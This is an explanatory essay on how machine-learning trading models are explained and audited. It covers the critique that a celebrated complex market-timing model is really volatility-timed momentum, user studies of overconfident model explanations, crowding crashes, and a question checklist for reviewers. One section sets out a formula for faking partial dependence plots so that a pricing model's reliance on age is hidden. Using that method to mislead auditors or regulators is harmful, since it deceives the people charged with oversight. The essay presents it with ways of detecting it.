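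(The t-statistic is 2.42 and not 2.9 mainly because Kelly and colleagues divided each return by the market's recent volatility before forecasting it. This can create predictability where there was none. If the market's expected return never changes, the expected return divided by volatility still rises whenever volatility falls. When Nagel made the same adjustment, the t-statistic was 2.81 and the other results matched the published ones.)

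The rule also explains the recession plot. Its positions fell ahead of recessions much as the model's did, because it cuts them as the predictors become more volatile, and the predictors are usually less volatile outside recessions. The model will cut its position before the next recession only if the predictors become volatile or the market's recent returns are poor. If a recession arrives after a calm and profitable year, the model will probably enter it with a large position, even though a risk manager who believed that it could foresee recessions would expect it to have cut its position beforehand.

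### Two tests on altered data

Nagel also tested this account by changing the data. In the first test, he added an artificial series to the market's returns so that they tended to reverse. A model that learned from its training data should stop following momentum. In the second, he left the returns unchanged and rebuilt each predictor from its own history, randomly flipping the sign of each month's unexpected change. This removed most of the predictors' information about future returns, but kept their slow movement and the timing of their volatile periods. A model that depended on that information should do much worse.

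The table gives the t-statistics for alpha. The last column shows what was left of the 12,000-feature model's alpha after including the simple rule.

| Data | 12,000 features | Kernel formula | Simple rule | 12,000 features, after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.42 | 2.90 | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −1.84 | −1.76 | −4.10 | −0.63 |
| Predictors' changes flipped at random | 2.16 | 2.64 | 3.68 | 0.81 |

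When returns reversed, the model kept following momentum and lost money. Its information ratio (the Sharpe ratio of the return that the market doesn't explain) fell from 0.255 to −0.193. The loss is not quite significant at the usual threshold, partly because the artificial series was more volatile than the market itself. But a model that merely failed to learn about reversals should have earned roughly nothing. It is hard to see why a model that learned momentum from real data would learn it again from data with the opposite pattern.

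In the second test, removing most of the information in the predictors lowered the model's information ratio only from 0.255 to 0.228. Nagel deliberately preserved the timing of volatile periods, and he acknowledges that the test therefore can't rule out that this timing is useful information.

The results were similar with longer training windows. The model's alpha had a t-statistic of 1.50 with a 60-month window and 1.39 with a 120-month window. Including the simple rule reduced both t-statistics to just under 0.6.

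### How much a model can learn from twelve months

Nagel also argues that no regression could have learned enough from 12 months to earn these returns. Twelve observations provide information about only 12 directions in a 12,000-dimensional space. If the features were independent and each had a small random effect on returns, the regression could recover on average only 0.1% (12/12,000) of the squared size of the true coefficients, even if returns contained no noise.

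The table shows the annual Sharpe ratio such a regression could achieve. The middle column uses the noise level from Kelly and colleagues' numerical examples. They reported an actual information ratio of about 0.3.

| Features | Realistic noise | No noise at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.06 | about 0.3 |
| 12,000 | 0.02 | about 0.1 |

The smaller model comes close to the actual result only if someone who knows the true coefficients can predict returns perfectly, which is absurd for the stock market. But the calculation assumes independent features, while the real ones are all functions of the same 15 predictors. This overlap might make learning easier, so the exact figures are less reliable than the derivation of the 12 weights.

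### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond to several critics and maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. They discuss how complex models learn from small samples and distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. The distinction matters here because, by a standard measure that Nagel cites, a ridgeless model fitted to 12 observations has an effective complexity of 12, however many features it has.

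In *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides from Seoul National University, 양 (2025) lists their answers next to the criticisms, including three answers to Nagel.

One of their answers is a null test of their own, in which they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that had similar persistence and correlations but no connection to returns. The model stopped working, which seems to contradict Nagel's second test. Nagel replies that their artificial predictors had constant volatility, whereas his kept the real volatile periods. If the model is momentum scaled by volatility, removing the changes in volatility should damage it and keeping them should not, which is what the two tests found. Together, the tests suggest that the timing of the predictors' volatility matters far more than whether the predictors rose or fell.

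Kelly and Malamud also object to the test with reversed returns. If someone changes the returns but not the predictors, they say, the model will naturally fail to find a connection. This objection is weak because one of the 15 predictors is last month's market return, which is what a model would need to detect reversals.

Their third answer is that Nagel's rule is a kind of distillation, a simple summary he extracted from the finished model. He did choose the rule after seeing what the model does, and he notes that volatility-timed momentum in the market index is not a well-known pattern. This is a fair defence if the question is whether the model led researchers to a strategy they would otherwise have missed, but it doesn't support the claim that the model learned the strategy from its training data. A distillation that matches the model is evidence about how the model works, regardless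 of when it was written.

They also respond to two other critics:

- Daniel Buncic found that simple models had higher Sharpe ratios once he included an intercept (a constant term) in the regression and combined the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answer that combining many simple models in effect creates a complex one, and that the simple models had much lower information ratios. They say they left out the intercept on purpose, because a model with one largely follows momentum.
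- Álvaro Cartea and colleagues showed that errors in measuring the predictors can make larger models worse. Kelly and Malamud answer that any model fails if someone adds enough noise, and that the real data show the opposite pattern.

They answered that they left out the intercept to stop the model from following momentum, but according to Nagel's derivation, the model follows momentum anyway.

### The missing intercept

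*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the intercept in more detail. In an ordinary regression, the intercept captures the average return, and the predictors account for departures from it. Kelly and Malamud justify leaving it out by saying that the average monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. But the regressions used returns divided by their recent volatility, and those scaled returns averaged 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

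Without an intercept, any constant part of the model's forecast has to come from the features. Many of them barely change over 12 months, so a weighted sum of them can act as a constant. To test whether this was happening, Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average over the window, which prevents the features from acting as an intercept. The table gives their results for the ridgeless model from 1931 to 2020. The "12-month average" strategy uses the market's average return over the same 12 months as its forecast.

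| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic after including the 12-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no intercept | 0.40 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| No intercept, averages subtracted from features | 0.18 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Intercept included | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12-month average alone | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| Holding the market | 0.51 | – | – |

Once the features could no longer imitate an intercept, the Sharpe ratio fell by more than half. Performance recovered when the researchers included a proper intercept, but the strategy's returns had a 0.86 correlation with those of the 12-month average, and it earned no significant alpha beyond them. The table also shows that holding the market had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of these strategies. Their appeal was the alpha, which an investor could add to an ordinary holding of stocks.

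The 12-month average that Guo and colleagues present as an alternative to Nagel's explanation is closely related to it. An average of the last 12 returns is itself a momentum rule, with equal weights and no adjustment for volatility. If the predictors didn't change during the window, each of Nagel's 12 weights would be 1/12 and the forecast would equal this average.

Nagel's rule seems to explain the original model better than the 12-month average does. Including Nagel's rule cut the t-statistic from 2.42 to 0.95, while including the 12-month average cut it only from 2.96 to 1.88. The two studies prepared the returns differently, so the comparison is rough. But the 12-month average was a standard benchmark long before anyone built the model, so Kelly and Malamud can't dismiss it as a distillation.

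Guo and colleagues ran a further null test on the version with an intercept. They replaced the features in each window with a block of the same length from a randomly chosen period, so that the model might forecast returns in the 1950s using interest rates and dividends from the 1990s. Over 100 repetitions, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real features. In this test, they also set the ridge penalty each month to whichever value best forecast the latest return. In nearly half of the months, this was the largest penalty available, which in effect switched the features off.

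They also explain why a model can improve as it grows even if there is nothing to find. If none of the features has any connection to returns, the ridgeless model's error above the unavoidable noise is approximately:

extra error = σ² / (P/T − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, P is the number of features and T is the number of months, with P greater than T. The formula assumes independent features. With 12 months of data, the extra error equals the noise variance for 24 features, a ninth of it for 120 and a thousandth for 12,000. An analyst who saw the error fall might think the larger models were finding more patterns, when fitting the noise was only doing less harm. Kelly and colleagues relied mainly on the rising Sharpe ratio, not on falling errors, so this argument weakens their case but does not settle the question.

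The strategies stopped working decades ago. The t-statistic for the 12-month average was 3.00 from 1931 to 1974 and 0.93 from 1975 to 2020. For the ridgeless model with an intercept, it fell from 3.59 to 0.97. Nagel found that almost all the gains came before the 1970s. We would expect this if the model always follows momentum and momentum in the market index faded. A model that learned from each new window could have switched to another strategy.

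### What the two sides still disagree about

Neither side disputes the strategy's simulated returns, which Nagel reproduced. The critics also don't deny that large models can outperform small ones. Nagel expects them to do so in general when the true relation is complicated and there is enough data, and Guo and colleagues don't reject the wider use of machine learning in finance. Kelly says the theory doesn't justify adding arbitrary predictors.

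The disagreement is about whether this model's returns are evidence that complexity helps. Kelly still presents them as such evidence, emphasizing that the benefit appears in "shockingly small samples". Both Nagel, and Guo and colleagues, think the benefit can't appear in small samples. The evidence on this model favours the critics, because the derivation is mostly algebra that anyone can check and the tests on altered data matched its predictions.

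The case made by Nagel and by Guo and colleagues is weaker for other models in the same line of research. Kelly and two co-authors found that Sharpe ratios also rose with complexity in foreign stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, but neither Nagel nor Guo and colleagues tested those markets. Nagel's mechanism could be at work wherever predictors change slowly and training windows are short.

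Nagel is more positive about models that compare individual stocks. Such a model can learn from thousands of stocks at once, and a 360-month window includes data on how similar companies performed decades ago. One of these models had a much higher Sharpe ratio with 360 months of data than with 12, which he takes as a sign of real learning. The market-timing model did worse with more data. Its information ratio was 0.255 with 12 months, 0.161 with 60 and 0.155 with 120. This is an odd result for a model that is supposed to be learning a complicated formula, although a short window can beat a long one for good reasons, such as changes in the market.

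### The inspection that would have revealed the mechanism first

Calculating the 12 weights would have exposed the mechanism earliest. An analyst can raise one of the 12 training returns by one percentage point, refit the model and record how much the forecast changes. The change, in percentage points, is the weight on that month. Twelve refits give all the weights for one forecast, without Nagel's kernel derivation or any artificial data. Repeating this for a few hundred forecasts would show that recent months usually get the most weight and that all the weights shrink when the predictors are volatile.

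The usual tools would probably have missed this, because they keep the trained model fixed and vary its inputs. The researchers trained a new model every month, so the simulation contains about a thousand models. A partial dependence plot or a set of Shapley values would describe how one of these models responds to inflation or dividends. The models all turn the latest returns into a forecast in the same way, but this is only visible when someone changes the training data.

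Studying individual features would have been even less useful. Nagel found that drawing a new set of random features hardly changed the weights. Any explanation of what feature 7,041 does would therefore describe something the model could lose with little change to its forecasts.

Kelly and colleagues suspected momentum, so they compared the model with a standard momentum rule, which divides the average return over the past 12 months by the volatility of those returns. They found that the rule did not account for the model's alpha. But the model's positions depend on the volatility of the predictors rather than the returns, and the model gives recent months more weight than older ones. If they had known the 12 weights, they could have seen both differences and tested the right rule.

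## Reviewing an explanation before approving a model

The economists who believed their market-timing model had learned to anticipate recessions had built it and could rerun any part of it. A risk manager deciding whether to approve a trading model, or an investor choosing a fund, usually sees only a few charts, presented by someone who believes them. Several experiments have tested what people conclude from explanations like these, and the results are mostly discouraging.

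### Feeling sure of a model without being able to predict it

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate their understanding of mechanical devices and of natural phenomena such as tides, and that they lower their ratings when asked to explain how these work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of a model produce the same illusion. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. The model was a random forest (100 decision trees that vote) and used seven facts about each borrower. The table coloured each fact red or blue according to its Shapley value, the share of the estimate credited to it. Participants could also call up new batches of requests or invent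 their own.

Participants then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their scores. Forty people did this with a moderator watching, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. The table gives their average ratings of their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Moderated | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing forecasts without explanations | – | 4.33 |
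| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their scores | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their ratings between exploring the explanations and seeing their scores. The crowd workers ended up less sure of themselves than before they saw any explanation.

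The model was tiny compared with trading models. Its seven inputs could describe only 384 different borrowers. Some participants still built rules from only some of the inputs, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are risky, and missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered.

Writing down an explanation lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes on it. The crowd workers spent less than seven minutes and stayed confident until they saw their scores. So a presenter who can describe a model fluently may still be unable to predict its output, and may not realize it.

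The study can't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody took the test without them. Anyone who gets a bad score will probably lower their rating. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI, so professionals might do better.

### Professionals and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists and machine-learning researchers examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which adds up separate curves, one for each input, that anyone can plot.

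The researchers prepared six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, as careless software might when filling in missing values with the average. The model's predictions therefore jumped at exactly 38. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four noticed the jump at 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

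The participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half of them saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly lower on whether it was ready to use. Across both groups, about two-thirds leaned towards using it. When the researchers asked what the score on the chart of overall importance meant, 1.9% described it accurately.

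The survey was a somewhat unfair test, since participants saw only the output of commands that other people had run and couldn't investigate further. Participants with more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to use the model, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. People who had the additive model read its charts more accurately than people who had SHAP, and were more suspicious of the model when the names were scrambled. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904, so in this case choosing the readable one meant giving up little or no accuracy.

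A later experiment included people who had no explanation tool. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners a dataset, a model and questions about both. Those with static charts from an explanation tool spent a fifth as much time on the task as those with no tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to encourage careful thought, also led to inaccurate answers and took more mental effort.

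The researchers' explanation is that people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survives the sinking of the Titanic, and the question is what change would reverse the prediction. Raising the age to 70 doesn't reverse it for someone in first class, though it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. A chart of the average effect of age makes this wrong answer easy to reach, while someone without the chart has to look at the data.

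Experience did not protect people in this study, whereas in the survey more experienced people were more cautious. These findings could both be right, because they concern different outcomes. People who answered accurately tended to feel less confident and more sceptical, and to find their tools harder to use. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an easy, polished presentation is a poor reason to approve a model.

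### A readable formula and an unusual input

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether these problems disappear when people can see the whole model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two facts about the apartment or eight.

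People who saw the two-fact formula were best at working out what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, most would have done better by copying the model exactly.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer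 made a significant difference.

The effect was also absent from the third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model. That may be because making their own estimates first led them to notice the odd layout, but the experiment differed from the others in several ways. The evidence is also limited because the participants were members of the public and the apartment with three bathrooms was invented, so it had no true price.

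A reviewer could make the same mistake with the model that forecasts −0.1 times last month's return. Suppose a company splits each share into ten and the data vendor fails to adjust the old price. The stock appears to have fallen 90%, so the model forecasts a gain of 9%. A reviewer who knows the formula can confirm that 9% is the correct output, and may approve the trade without asking whether the stock really fell. A warning that the input was far outside its usual range would be more useful than the formula.

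However, the researchers found the model's weakness with bathrooms by reading its formula. This helped them because they were looking for a case where the model would fail. The participants were pricing one apartment after another, which is closer to what a busy reviewer does.

### How people in trading live with opaque models

Those experiments dealt with loans, incomes and apartments. The evidence on trading models comes from sociologists who have interviewed and observed the people who build and run them.

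In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied how one trading firm tried to explain the predictions of its deep neural networks. They describe the effort as a form of interaction between people and machine, with both anthropomorphic elements, in which people treat a machine as if it were human, and technomorphic ones, in which people take on the machine's terms. They liken the result to companionship between species.

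The comparison is partly apt, because people who live with a dog learn to anticipate it without knowing how its brain works, and traders who watch a model every day may likewise learn to anticipate its trades. This is real knowledge, and traders who have it might even do well on a prediction test. But it comes only from the conditions in which they have watched the model, so it has the same gap as an explanation based only on calm days. It is also hard to pass on to someone who hasn't watched the model, such as a risk manager.

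Other firms have the same problem. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people using machine learning for investment, trading or risk management. Firms adopt these models to reduce uncertainty about markets, but then face uncertainty about the models. Hansen and Borch call this "critical model uncertainty", the inability to explain how and why a model reaches its predictions. *Model Talk*, another interview study of algorithmic trading, argues that complex models displace human judgement.

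Borch has since written a book based on more than 200 interviews and over ten years of fieldwork. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), describes trading systems that are increasingly opaque even to their designers. The interviews make it likely that when a reviewer asks for a full explanation of a deep network, the presenter doesn't have one. They can't show whether anyone's understanding of a model was correct, or whether firms that understood more lost less money.

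### A plot that someone has made to look neutral

In the 2025 journal article *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang show how a dishonest presenter could fool a reviewer. They worked with insurance prices, where a company might want to hide how much age affects the prices its model sets.

The trick uses the impossible combinations behind a partial dependence plot. When an analyst overwrites every customer's age with 20, some of the altered records describe people who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held a licence for 40 years. Changing the model's answers for these impossible people changes the plot but affects almost no real customer. The altered model is:

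a(x) = (1 − c(x)) × f(x) + c(x) × g(x)

Here f is the original model, and c is a second model that outputs 0 if a record looks real and 1 if it looks artificial. For artificial records, the altered model uses g, an answer chosen to pull the average to wherever the company wants it. If a share λ of the altered records look artificial and the original model's average on the rest is ρ, the required answer is:

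g = (target − (1 − λ) × ρ) / λ

Suppose the original model predicts 16 claims a year per 100 drivers aged 20, and the company wants the plot to show the overall average of 10. If 60% of the altered records look artificial, g has to be (10 − 0.4 × 16)/0.6, which is 6. The plot then shows 10 claims at age 20, but the company still charges real 20-year-olds based on 16.

Building c is not difficult. The researchers invented records by drawing each fact separately at random, then trained a small neural network to tell them apart from real ones.

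In tests on about 100,000 French car-insurance records and data about 5,855 criminal offenders in Florida, the method flattened two plots at once while keeping most of the original predictions. The plots were for age and vehicle value in the insurance data, and for age and race in the Florida data. Age had a correlation of 0.92 with another input in the insurance data, which makes people with impossible combinations of inputs easy to detect. But the method also worked on simulated data in which every pair of inputs had a correlation of only 0.3. There the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions, while the plots hid the effect of an input that mattered and showed a strong effect for one that didn't.

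The same could happen with a trading model. An outside manager might want to hide from investors how heavily a strategy depends on one risky input, and a researcher might want a model approved before bonuses are set. A model's predictions for impossible combinations of inputs can also flatten a plot without anyone intending it.

### How to catch it

The most direct check is to average the model's forecasts for real customers of each age, leaving out the altered records. In the example, the average for real 20-year-olds is 16, while the plot shows 10. Huang and Hooker, in an article for business readers, recommend examining real outputs for defined groups of customers in this way. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating, because if young drivers tend to own riskier cars, their forecasts will be higher even if the model never uses age.

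A reviewer can also ask for the individual lines behind the plot, one for each customer. At age 20, the model forecasts exactly 6 for everyone whose altered record looks artificial, so their lines all pass through one point. This would rarely happen with a model that hasn't been manipulated. Xin and colleagues found that they could spot the manipulation only when they plotted all the lines. Curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles, which seem like a sensible summary, revealed much less. They add that a more careful attacker might be able to make the lines look normal too.

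Their attack works only if the reviewer can't read the code, which would reveal a second model that classifies records as real or not. The attacker could instead train a single network to behave the same way. This would give less control over the plot, but the code would reveal little. Other researchers have fooled LIME and SHAP with a similar method, so asking for a different kind of chart is not a reliable defence. Hansen and Loftus, in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, go further and say that auditors who can't see inside a model may have only methods with severe limitations.

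### What regulators and investors ask for

According to Xin and colleagues, 2022 guidance from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners calls for insurers that set prices with tree-based models to provide a plot of this kind for each predictor and a rational explanation of its shape. It also recommends charts of which variables matter most, and suggests that regulators obtain a table of the correlations between predictors. In California, three mandatory factors must carry more weight in car-insurance prices than any optional ones.

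A partial explanation could satisfy the request for plots, because each plot covers one predictor and the request doesn't require the plots to account for the whole model together. A manipulated plot could satisfy it too, and would be easier to explain rationally than the model's real behavior. The table of correlations is useful because it shows which plots depend on combinations of values that no real person has. But low correlations don't guarantee that a plot can be trusted, as the simulated data showed. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model doesn't discriminate.

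These rules protect insurance buyers and don't cover trades. Investment professionals have a broader standard. According to the CFA Institute blog post *Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain a Single Trade* (2026), the institute's members need a reasonable and adequate basis for their recommendations, which includes understanding the assumptions and limitations of quantitative models. An explanation labeled as covering only calm markets fits this standard better than a confident account of the whole model, because it states a limitation.

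The post suggests that investors choose one trade from the last quarter and ask the manager why the model made it. In a strong answer, the manager names the signals behind the trade and connects them to economic logic. In a weaker one, the manager lists the signals, perhaps with Shapley values, but can't explain why they should have had that effect. The most worrying answer is to point to the fund's overall performance.

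It is a good opening question because a manager can't prepare the answer in advance. But managers get the most credit for an economically sensible story, and people can tell sensible stories about almost anything. In the 2020 survey, one participant looked at the scrambled charts and explained that a married, white, college-educated person would have a high income, "which makes actual sense". The post also gives no evidence that managers who answer well later perform better.

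A follow-up question makes it harder to pass the test with an explanation that only sounds plausible. If the manager says the model bought a stock because it had risen, the investor can ask what the model would have done that day if the stock had fallen or the market had been under stress. The manager commits to an answer, then runs the model to check it.

### Questions for the person presenting the explanation

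Each of these questions would have exposed a mistake that researchers have documented, and a reviewer can ask them without understanding the model better than the presenter does.

1. Can a colleague who has read only your explanation predict what the model will do? Choose ten calm days and ten stressed ones that the colleague hasn't seen, and ask for a buy or sell decision on each. Someone who thinks the momentum-and-reversal model always follows momentum will get ten right, no better than guessing. The crowd workers in Chromik's study stayed confident until they saw a score like this.
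2. What did you expect the chart to show before you made it? Without a written expectation, people tend to accept whatever appears, as the data scientist did with the jump in income at age 38.
3. What do the numbers on this axis measure? Hardly anyone in the survey of practitioners could say, and most were still willing to use the model.
4. Do the model's forecasts on real days show the same pattern as the plot? For the altered insurance models, they did not.
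5. On which days does the explanation fail, and how much money depends on those days? An explanation can match 95% of a model's forecasts by variance and account for none of its profit.
6. What did the same analysis find in a network that had learned nothing? In the study of a network trained on stock prices, the internal features identified market conditions only slightly better than those of an untrained network.
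7. What happens if you change the training data and fit the model again? The 12,000-feature model went on following momentum even when its training returns tended to reverse, which no chart of the finished model would have shown.
8. Who gets a warning when an input is unlike anything the model has seen? People who could read the apartment formula were worse at noticing the odd apartment until a message pointed it out.
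9. Can I run the model on inputs of my own choosing? Manipulated plots work best on a reviewer who has to accept the presenter's charts. If the answer is no, for example because an outside manager wants to protect a strategy, the investor can still name the inputs and ask for the forecasts. The investor should choose them after the manager has committed to an explanation, and include some from markets that the explanation doesn't mention.

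## When the forecasting model is only one part of the trading system

A firm could still lose money on a forecast that everyone understands, even if the presenter answered all nine questions well. Firms usually pass their forecasts to an optimiser, a program that decides how much of each stock to hold. Risk limits then cap the positions, other software sends the orders, and the profit depends partly on what other traders are doing in the same stocks.

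An optimiser can even trade against the forecast it receives. The standard kind weighs expected profit against risk. For two equally volatile stocks, A and B, it makes the position in A proportional to:

(forecast for A − ρ × forecast for B) / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two stocks' returns. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the position in B. Suppose the forecasts are +1.1% for A and +1.0% for B, and the firm holds $1 million for each percentage point the formula gives.

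| Correlation | Position in A | Position in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buy $0.8 million | Buy $0.6 million |
| 0.99 | Buy $5.5 million | Short $4.5 million |

Shorting a stock means selling borrowed shares, which loses money if the price rises. At a correlation of 0.99, the optimiser treats the stocks as near-copies and bets heavily on the small difference between them. If A then rises 1.1% and B rises 3%, both forecasts had the right direction, but the first pair of positions gains about $27,000 while the second loses about $73,000. Someone who understood only the forecasts would have expected the firm to buy B. If the firm can't borrow any shares of B, it can only buy A, which leaves it with $5.5 million of A and nothing to offset it.

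### Searching the whole system for bad inputs

In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) built a small trading system and searched for ordinary-looking inputs that would make it trade badly. They picked eight S&P 500 stocks at random and collected five years of tweets about each company. A language model scored the tweets as positive, neutral or negative, which gave 13 daily inputs, such as the average positive score and the number of tweets. A neural network used these inputs and past prices to forecast how far the stock would move between the market's open and close. The forecast was a probability distribution with a centre, a width and a tail thickness. Under the simplest trading rule, the system bought the stock at the open whenever the distribution's centre was above zero and sold it at the close.

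The search starts from real inputs and a goal, such as raising the centre of the forecast. It calculates how strongly the centre responds to each input on each past day, then moves the most influential input a small step in the direction that serves the goal. If the step would take that input outside its historical range, the search moves on to the next most influential one. It repeats this many times.

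The table shows what happened when the researchers raised the centre. The error is the average size of the forecasting mistake as a multiple of the actual price move. The return is for the simplest rule over the roughly five-month test period.

| Stock | Error before | Error after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autodesk | 1.67 | 4.10 | −11.3% | −8.5% |
| BorgWarner | 1.35 | 1.95 | 4.3% | −4.6% |
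| Cardinal Health | 1.26 | 2.48 | −11.7% | −15.6% |
| Celanese | 1.40 | 1.53 | 42.8% | 33.3% |
| Charter | 1.79 | 1.87 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Diamondback | 1.98 | 3.16 | 43.2% | −2.1% |
| Hasbro | 1.91 | 4.99 | 19.2% | 5.6% |
| Xilinx | 1.13 | 1.21 | 11.5% | 4.2% |

Forecasts got worse for all eight stocks and returns fell for seven, but only two of the six profitable stocks became unprofitable. Autodesk's forecasts got much worse, yet the trading rule lost less money on it. Deza and colleagues conclude that forecast errors alone are not enough to cause a trading loss. If a forecast drops from 4% to 2%, the rule still makes the same purchase, and a bad forecast can save money by stopping the firm from buying a stock on a day when it falls. With Charter, the rule traded on 75% of days instead of 40%, but the average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%, so the total return hardly changed.

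The buy-or-don't-buy rule also limits the search for inputs that cause losses. A tiny change in the forecast usually changes no trades, so the search has no slope to follow towards a loss. The researchers instead searched for inputs that changed the forecast and measured the losses afterwards, so they may have missed worse inputs.

The results have other limitations. The researchers checked each input's range separately, so the search could produce combinations that never occur, such as a much higher average positive score without an increase in the number of positive tweets. They also left the actual price moves unchanged. This is a fair simulation of a faulty data feed, but in a real market, prices would probably change along with the mood. The network had also overfitted badly. On Charter, the simplest rule returned 12,383% in the training period and 12% in the test period. The method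 seems more useful than these numbers, and a firm could run it on its own system and compare the results with those from random changes of the same size.

### August 2007: sound forecasts and a crowd of sellers

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative stock funds lost more than seemed possible under their models. Few have published their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, it bought the stocks that had done worse than average the day before and shorted the ones that had done better, in equal dollar amounts.

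They calculated that the strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. To keep earning the 1998 return, a fund would have had to borrow more, until it held nearly $8 of positions (half bought, half shorted) for every $1 of capital. The table shows the week with and without that leverage.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy, unleveraged | Strategy, 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
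| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds suddenly liquidated their portfolios, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This pushed down the stocks that similar funds owned and pushed up the ones they had shorted. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The rebound on Friday fits this account well, because prices would probably have stayed where they were if the strategy had stopped working.

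They also describe a thought experiment in which many funds buy stocks with odd identification numbers and short those with even ones. If one big fund closes its positions, the others lose money, however well the strategy normally does. So the losses would have happened whether or not the pattern behind the trades was real.

The evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions or borrowing, and their one strategy ignores trading costs. In a follow-up also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) found some support in records of individual trades. They ranked stocks on five well-known measures, such as how cheap a company is relative to its accounts. In early August, these rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between stocks, after never reaching 5% before July. A portfolio that bought cheap stocks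 and shorted expensive ones at 8:1 leverage would have lost 24% between the morning of August 1 and the close on August 7. They also found signs that market-makers, the firms that normally take the other side of trades, pulled back from August 8. Khandani and Lo had written in the first paper that industry insiders already knew what had happened, but in the second they doubted that even the people involved had seen the whole picture.

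Inspecting the forecasting model would not have revealed any of this, because nothing inside it records who else owns the same stocks or how much they have borrowed. But if the firm had learned from inspection that its model favored cheap stocks, it could have guessed that many other models did too.

Milder versions keep happening. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites an estimate that quantitative stock funds lost 4.2% between June and late July 2025, while US shares rose about 8%. Stocks that many investors had shorted went up, and those that were also volatile rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A risk manager who added up a fund's exposures one by one would therefore have underestimated the loss. MSCI's explanation is plausible, but it didn't have the funds' holdings, and it has a commercial interest because it sells tools for measuring crowding.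 It happened again in the summer of 2026, when systematic funds' gains for the year shrank from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% in early July, according to a Goldman Sachs note reported in Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*.

### Two Sigma: the approved model was not the one running

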